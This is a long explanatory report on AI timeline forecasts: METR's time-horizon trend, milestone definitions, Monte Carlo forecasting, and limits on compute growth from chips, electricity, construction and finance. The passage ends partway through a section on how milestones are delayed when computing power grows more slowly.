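# Factors outside the model in AI timeline forecasts: bottlenecks, organisational friction, regulation and shocks

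## What a capability model predicts and what it leaves out

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters have used many such levels, including matching humans at every task. Much of the recent quantitative work focuses on a narrower milestone, the point at which AI can take over AI research, or at least the programming in it. This milestone interests forecasters because systems that do AI research could speed up the arrival of better systems.

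Many AI timeline forecasts take their dates from capability models, which extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do until it reaches a chosen milestone. An outside-the-model factor is anything that affects the date but is absent from the particular model in use, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a mistake in the modeller's code. Every capability model has such factors. Forecasters who take them seriously give both the model's output and an all-things-considered forecast, which is the probability distribution they hold after adjusting that output for what the model omits.

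### The time horizon trend

Several of these models extend the time-horizon trend from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

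To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length h / 4^(1/b).

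A system with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily work unattended for 8 hours or do an employee's day of work. Most paid work is messier than the tasks in METR's suite, nearly all of which can be scored automatically. METR's human testers also come to each task without background, as a new hire would.

Horizons have grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, 40 minutes for its o1 of December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. On a logarithmic scale such points lie near a straight line, which is to say that the horizon doubles at a roughly steady interval. That makes extrapolation easy. If the horizon now is H₀, the milestone needs H₁, and each doubling takes D months, the wait is

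T = D × log₂(H₁/H₀)

For illustration, a horizon of 8 hours that doubles every 7 months would reach a milestone of one working month, or 160 hours, in about 30 months. This is a twentyfold increase, which takes about 4.3 doublings.

The figures for late 2026 show considerably faster progress. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in two doublings, or about seven months.

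The starting horizon is inside a logarithm in the formula, so a modest error in it changes the forecast only slightly. In March, METR (2026) estimated, with much uncertainty, that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, which would shift the forecast by about a month at the current pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because the doubling time multiplies the whole result. In its January revision of the task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the full record and 131 days for systems from 2023 onward. In the illustration above, these two estimates from the same data give forecasts of 28 months and a little under 19 months.

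Some errors in the starting point are large, however. As Lee points out, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the system solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR later warned that any reading above 16 hours on that suite was unreliable, and the November round adds much longer tasks.

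Doublings may also not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading systems passed that range some time ago, and outside it the relation is close to the one METR assumes. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to fit one line through the whole history.

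The trend covers work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November round also included tasks that call for judgment, in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of them useful. Leaving out such tasks may be acceptable in a forecast of coding automation, but it is a serious gap in a forecast of research automation.

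### The milestones

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. It was published in April 2025 and underlies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. By its definition, a company has an SC when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which experiments are worth running.

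To use METR's trend, a forecaster must estimate what time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would have, with very little evidence. Lifland's median estimate was 10 years, while his co-author Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, these estimates differ by more than six doublings, or over two years at the 4.5-month doubling time they both used.

Lifland's 10-year figure already allows for test tasks being tidier than real work and for METR's testers being unfamiliar with them. For real work done by the best people with strong incentives, Lifland's figure was six months, a twentieth as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a check on that ratio, using data from Google and OpenAI on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the in-house horizon at around 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and finds that benchmark-based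 estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. These gaps are roughly one doubling larger than Lifland's factor of 20, so their size alone moves an SC date by months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, though this is only a few months of data from one company. If that finding holds up, it would matter more to the forecast, because a widening gap would mean that the trend's slope is wrong as well as its level.

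The successor to the 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), instead forecasts the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This is a lower bar than the SC, because an AC has to replace the coding staff but doesn't have to work thirty times as fast as the best engineer. Forecast dates for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable.

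The newer model also changes what the forecaster extrapolates. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC would require, then separately projects when a company will have that much. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times the computing power and its algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises twelvefold. A straight line drawn against the calendar assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing as it did, and a forecaster can change that assumption only by redrawing the line. When computing power and algorithms are separate terms, the forecaster can slow one of them and see how the date changes.

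Neither refinement settles what horizon an AC needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one, largely because of a single impressive system. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the same group preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1x means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, 20x for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. People disagree less about the uplift an AC implies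 than about its horizon, but uplift is hard to measure, and much of the evidence for it comes from employees' self-reports.

### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models for the SC. Their time-horizon-extension method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. With Lifland's requirement of 10 years, the horizon must double about 16 times, and at a constant 4.5 months per doubling that takes 73 months. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total for *n* doublings is then

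4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

which comes to about 37 months for the same 16 doublings. However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so on this assumption the horizon passes every finite length before the end of 2028. One choice about the shape of the curve halves the wait. The method then makes smaller corrections for cost and speed and for unreleased systems, and adds a speed-up from AI assistance along the way.

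The inputs are uncertain, so each gets a range instead of a single number. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each range, calculates the date when the milestone is reached, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates. Half of the runs reach the milestone by the median date, a tenth by the 10th percentile and nine tenths by the 90th. The 80% interval is the span between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Lifland's median for this method was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

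This skew is typical, and it comes partly from the model's inputs. For instance, the allowance for making an SC cheap and fast enough had a median of 4 months and an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months. The low end of that interval is 3.5 months below the median, while the high end is 26 months above it. Several inputs skewed this way together produce a long tail of late dates.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method is another way to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC). It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with numerical scores, and estimates when AI systems will roughly match the best humans on it. It then adds time for each gap between such a system and an SC, such as coping with very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, before any speed-up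 from AI assistance. That total includes 5.5 months for gaps not yet identified.

### Inside one model, outside another

That last entry shows that what counts as "outside the model" varies from one model to another. An allowance for the unknown is usually the first thing a forecaster adds by hand afterwards, but here the model includes it. The benchmarks-and-gaps method also adds time for slow adoption, which the time-horizon-extension method does not list as an input, even though the same forecasters present both methods in one document. The table compares a plain extension of METR's line with the two later forecasts.

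| Factor | METR's line against the calendar | *AI 2027* forecast (April 2025) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the growth of computing power | absent | inside, crudely | inside |
| AI assistance speeding up AI research | absent | inside | inside |
| Doublings getting easier or harder | absent | inside | inside |
| Experiment compute, the computing power for testing research ideas | absent | absent | inside |
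| Government or self-imposed slowdown | absent | assumed not to happen | absent; assumed not to happen since August 2026 |

Lifland and Jurkovic stated at the start that their forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. The 2025 model did account for slower growth in computing power, which is different from a supply chain disruption, so someone who adds a further delay for scarce chips may be counting the same delay twice.

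### Five kinds of omitted factor

**Slower growth of inputs.** AI companies may run short of chips, electricity, money or researchers. Progress would then slow, mainly causing capabilities to arrive later than forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, and still expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow. Capabilities could instead arrive earlier than forecast if companies build faster than the forecaster assumed.

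**Limits inside the research process.** AI agents can write code for more experiments than a company has the computing power to run. This too delays the milestone, and it delays automating all research more than automating coding, because faster coding helps less and less once experiments are the bottleneck. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to its model, the forecast date for a superhuman coder (SC) became about a year later.

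**Organisational friction** covers the time a company needs to adopt a system, review its output and come to trust it. Whether this delays a milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. An SC exists once a company *could* run it on the stated terms, so slow adoption doesn't change the SC date, though it postpones the faster research that people expect from an SC. If a milestone is defined by actual use, slow adoption delays the milestone itself.

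**Deliberate restriction and shocks** include laws, agreed pauses, wars and disasters. A forecast that assumes them away estimates when the milestone would arrive if none of them happened. A forecast of the actual date must include the probability of an interruption, which mostly lengthens the late tail of the distribution.

Besides leaving factors out, a model may contain errors in how it handles the factors it includes. The curve may have the wrong shape, the benchmark may measure the wrong thing, or the code may have a bug. In principle, such errors widen the distribution of forecast dates on both sides, but forecasters have tended to treat them as a reason for later dates.

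The autumn of 2026 gave a strong example in the other direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's systems had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. A simple extension of METR's trend line has no term for AI speeding up research. The AI Futures Model has one, but it was far too weak. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the part of the acceleration due to AI at 1.7x, and even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. All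 of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows the work.

The evidence covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. Even so, a forecaster who had adjusted the August model only for sources of delay would have moved its dates in the wrong direction.

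## Chips, electricity, construction and money: how fast computing power can grow

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but capability trends still depend on many years of rapid growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for notable AI systems has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Anyone who extends a capability trend assumes that this growth will continue at roughly the same rate. That would require factories to make the chips, builders to finish the data centres, power plants to supply the electricity, and someone to pay for it all before the revenue arrives.

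### From silicon to a working data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips but don't manufacture them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, in fabrication plants ("fabs") mostly in Taiwan. It needs lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies at high speed. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

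Producing a chip takes months with existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Delays last years when a supplier has to add capacity.

The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which now draw about a gigawatt (GW), more than the average consumption of San Diego. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that they rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Much of the cost of growth therefore appears first in those companies' accounts.

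### How large a training run could be by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-4 took about 2e25 (2 followed by 25 zeros). For each constraint, Epoch estimated the supply available by 2030 and the largest training run it would allow.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
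|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | a minimum time for each sequential step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip released in 2022. A token is a fragment of text or its counterpart in images and sound. The latency limit exists because some training steps must happen in sequence. A company can process more data in parallel at each step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less.

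Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit, followed by chips. Epoch based its electricity estimate on the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

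The estimate concerned what was technically feasible. Epoch did not analyse in depth whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Epoch's central estimate for electricity now looks too cautious. It was that AI data centres in the United States would have around 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023. The world total was already about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the US share of AI computing power since 2022 as 72%. If the US share of the electricity is similar, the country had more than 20 GW at the end of 2025, over two thirds of the 2030 figure.

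The 2025 report went further and predicted that the trend would probably continue. By 2030 the largest training runs would use about 1e29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading systems of 2025, on hardware costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI gave three kinds of event as the likeliest causes of a departure from trend:

- a change in how society coordinates AI development, such as a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation
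- a shortage of chips or energy for AI clusters
- a change in how AI is made, such as substantial automation of research

Automated research could make progress faster than the trend, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun. Epoch treated investment as a key uncertainty among the inputs, though it found spending plans consistent with continued growth until at least 2028.

The report's figures also imply a limit on the growth of training compute, even without any shortage. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year in the report, while the world's installed AI computing power grows only 2.3-fold. Training compute can outpace the total for a while because a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. At those rates, the share would roughly double every year and reach 40% in 2029. Several companies compete for these chips and also need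 them to serve customers, so by about then training compute could grow only slightly faster than the total supply.

### Why larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow sooner than this. They based their argument on lead time, the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it.

The second phase of Colossus, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A project a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Those returns become visible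 only once the hardware is running and customers are using the product. Larger stages take longer to reach that point because they need things nobody has built yet.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
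| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Much of the time needed to upgrade a fab is spent waiting for ASML's machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The rest is spent installing them and raising the share of usable chips. Constructing a new fab in the United States has taken around two and a half years, and planning and permits can add years more.

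Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power lengthens the lead time by around a year. They apply this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. If that pace held, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The delay reaches five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps above $15 billion, because each stage has to wait for the one before and the extra months add up. A simple calculation gives a similar delay, of about four years. Suppose each round of investment multiplies the stock by 2.2 and the first round takes 12 months. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.2 is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each round takes about four months longer than the last. The first five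 rounds therefore take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. Reaching a trillion dollars takes 5.3 rounds. Counting from mid-2025, constant 12-month rounds end in late 2030, and the lengthening rounds end in late 2034.

The article is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Edelman and Ho first give "around a year" per tenfold increase in investment, but near the end they treat 8 months as their estimate and suggest it could be as low as 4. In the same calculation, 8 months gives mid-2033 and 4 months gives early 2032. Their table fits the one-year figure better, because lead times rise from zero to between four and five years over four tenfold increases in investment.

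The slowdown applies to a company's total computing power. Edelman and Ho note that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of it. That would leave less for other uses, including the experiments needed to develop new algorithms.

Edelman and Ho also give reasons why the slowdown might be milder. If benchmarks, or laws relating computing power to economic value, predicted returns well enough, investors would not have to wait for each product. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for everything at once, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. AI and robots might speed up design and construction. The clearest counterexample to long lead times is the first phase of Colossus, which took 122 days, while projects of that size typically take about two years. Edelman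 and Ho still expect lead times to lengthen enough to slow growth.

Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can build a data centre quickly. It's weaker evidence about the bottom of the table, since it needed only around 300 MW and used chips from existing fabs. No fab has been built in anything like the 122 days Colossus took. The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger at the scale where AI companies need new fabs than at the scale where they only need more data centres.

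### Chip supply in 2026

A slowdown of the size Edelman and Ho predicted would be hard to see this early. In the calculation above, OpenAI's computing stock, measured in dollars, would be growing about 1.8-fold a year by late 2026, compared with 2.2-fold before. Computing power grows faster than these figures because a dollar buys more of it each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

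The best evidence on the industry as a whole comes from Epoch AI, which found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's accounts included its new Rubin chips.

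These figures cover only newly added computing power. The total stock has grown faster, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards the same rate, so extending the 3.3-fold trend would be too optimistic even without a new shortage. The 2.3-fold growth assumed in *AI in 2030*, however, now looks slightly low.

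Counting only arithmetic operations also understates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Both have improved. Epoch AI reported in November that, by a measure that includes them, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure may be more relevant for a company that wants to run many AI researchers at once.

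Shortages have nonetheless held back chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. All three memory makers were effectively sold out when Epoch published in May 2026, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them.

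Suppliers can respond quickly to a shortage, as TSMC did with packaging. Its packaging capacity rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, according to figures Epoch AI uses. The packaging shortage therefore slowed chip production for a few quarters without stopping its growth. The memory shortage is taking longer to resolve, but overall chip additions have kept growing 2.5-fold a year during it. That trend already includes the shortage's effect, so a forecaster who extends it should lower the forecast for memory only if the shortage gets worse.

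The supply of logic dies may be harder to expand. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. When they needed more dies, they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. They will have less room to do this as AI takes a larger share of production, and Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Once few other customers are left to outbid, making more dies will require more fabs, and a new fab takes four to five years. If Edelman and Ho's slowdown comes, it is most likely to start with logic dies.

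### Data centres and electricity

The largest single data centres have grown at least as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine-month doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for earlier systems. The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing power has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and electrical capacity 2.3-fold, a difference that matches the roughly 40% by which chips become more energy-efficient each year.

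The schedule for sites under construction implies slower growth. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site doubles about every 16 months. In June 2026, Epoch also expected a new record for computing power in July and then none until October 2027.

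This may be an early sign of longer lead times, but part of it arises because Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that starts construction in early 2027 could still set a record in 2028. The gap in 2027 is harder to explain this way, since less time remains to fill it. It matters less if companies spread training over several sites, as some already do.

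The 2e29 FLOP run in the 2024 estimate would need roughly 6 GW. New Carlisle has about 1.2 GW, including cooling, so reaching 6 GW would take 2.3 more doublings. A single site reaches that capacity in autumn 2028 if capacity doubles every 10 months, or in late 2029 if it doubles every 16 months. Even the slower schedule meets Epoch's 2030 date, but only just.

Individual projects also partly check Edelman and Ho's lead times. In 2025 they expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch's November 2026 ranking lists Hyperion as reaching its planned 1,632 MW in 2028. Edelman and Ho also noted that the developer Crusoe planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW by 2026. The Stargate site there, which serves OpenAI, now has about 824 MW for computing equipment, or around 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling, so it's close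 to schedule.

However, construction times understate lead times. Epoch AI measures construction from when satellite images or permits show that builders have begun to clear the land. By then the company has chosen a site, raised money and arranged a power supply. A project that takes under two years to build may have a lead time of three years.

Electricity affects lead times mainly through this earlier stage. The country has plenty of land, but few sites have a large grid connection, finished permits and equipment on order. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack worked with several developers that already held such sites, so it did not have to wait for one company to prepare each in turn. A company that can't get a connection can generate its own power from gas, or from solar panels and batteries. In December 2025, Ho, Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck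 than most people think. The growth in capacity since then supports this view, at least for the first few gigawatts at each company.

Local opposition to data centres works in the same way. A town that refuses a project sends the developer back to look for another site with a grid connection, but doesn't reduce the number of chips TSMC makes. How much a refusal hurts a company depends on how many alternative sites it has. Epoch tracks 86 sites that together have an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, an average of about half a percent each, so losing one ordinary site would hardly affect a forecast. Refusals across many towns would matter more because they would drive up the price of the remaining connections and lengthen the search for each new site. They would mostly affect projects that have not broken ground, which would open in 2028 or later.

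### Who pays

The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026, while the cash from their operations rose about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and expected spending to overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened slightly earlier for the big cloud companies, in the second quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion over the 12 months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

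None of this forces the companies to stop, because they remain very profitable and can borrow or issue shares. Even as their cash ran down, Wall Street's consensus forecast for their AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But growth now depends on how much lenders and shareholders are willing to provide, whereas cloud companies could previously pay for it out of their own income.

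Anthropic is a test of that willingness. In November 2025, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They lent about another $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. This comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure.

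Other companies carry much of the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centres. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's support, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

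Edelman and Ho's argument assumes that investors wait to see returns from one stage before they fund the next. Anthropic's lenders instead put together much of the money in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply, and they lent against future lease payments. As long as investors behave like this, companies can start the next project before the last one has paid off, so lead times delay individual projects but slow the overall rate of growth much less.

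It is less certain that investors will keep doing so at a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the price Anthropic's lenders paid for the first gigawatt, the chips alone would cost around $700 billion. Google, which provides guarantees, is also one of the companies whose spending is outrunning their cash. Unlike Epoch, The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a total of nearly $7 trillion for the data centres that the consultancy McKinsey expects the world to need by 2030. The two views are compatible if they refer to different dates. A fast-growing company could raise tens of billions of dollars in early 2026, but that doesn't show that trillions will be available by 2030.

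AI companies also have to order capacity before they know how much they will sell. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much erodes a company's profits, while buying too little forces it to turn customers away, as Anthropic was doing in April. Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, said that small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes within a year or two (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Revenue that grows 10% a month is nearly ten times as large after two years, but at 8% a month it grows only about sixfold. A company that ordered for 10% growth and got 8% would by then have over 50% more capacity than it needed.

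A loss of investor confidence would slow the growth of computing power only after a delay. The lenders to Anthropic's chip project release their money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A fall in AI share prices does not cancel such contracts, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive and makes lenders and guarantors more careful about the next project. A loss of confidence in late 2026 would therefore leave most of the capacity due in 2027 in place and reduce what opens from 2028 onwards. This means that a forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 depends mostly on chips that companies have already installed or ordered, while a forecast for the early 2030s depends heavily on whether investors keep paying.

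## How much later a milestone arrives when computing power grows more slowly

To estimate the delay from slower growth in computing power, a forecaster has to decide how much of the growth in capability depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power starts to grow half as fast, the time horizon does too.

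### The proportionality rule

The derivation starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, written as training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

The second comes from the economics of innovation. It describes how fast algorithms improve when a company spends an amount *E* of computing power on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

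Here λ sets how much faster algorithms improve with more experiments, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ, slowing progress, and rises when A^β grows more slowly, speeding progress up. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. With compute growing as fast as it has, most of the adjustment takes only months.

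Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the sum of the rates for training compute and algorithms, so

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + (λ/β) × experiment compute growth)

If a company splits its research computing between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, and this becomes

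horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant, which requires F to be a power law. They put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so ten times as much research compute gives a horizon nearly eight times as long.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially are proportional in this way, so two steady trends do not show that one causes the other. The rule needs a test that does not rely on how the two quantities grew over time.

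### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI models trained with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for different model families. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers released several sizes trained in much the same way. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

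Once each pairing of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points (R² = 0.906). But the points level off at the top end, where forecasters most need the line to be accurate.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between them. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model. This raised R² to 0.949. A curve fits better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972, and it bends downwards, so each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less.

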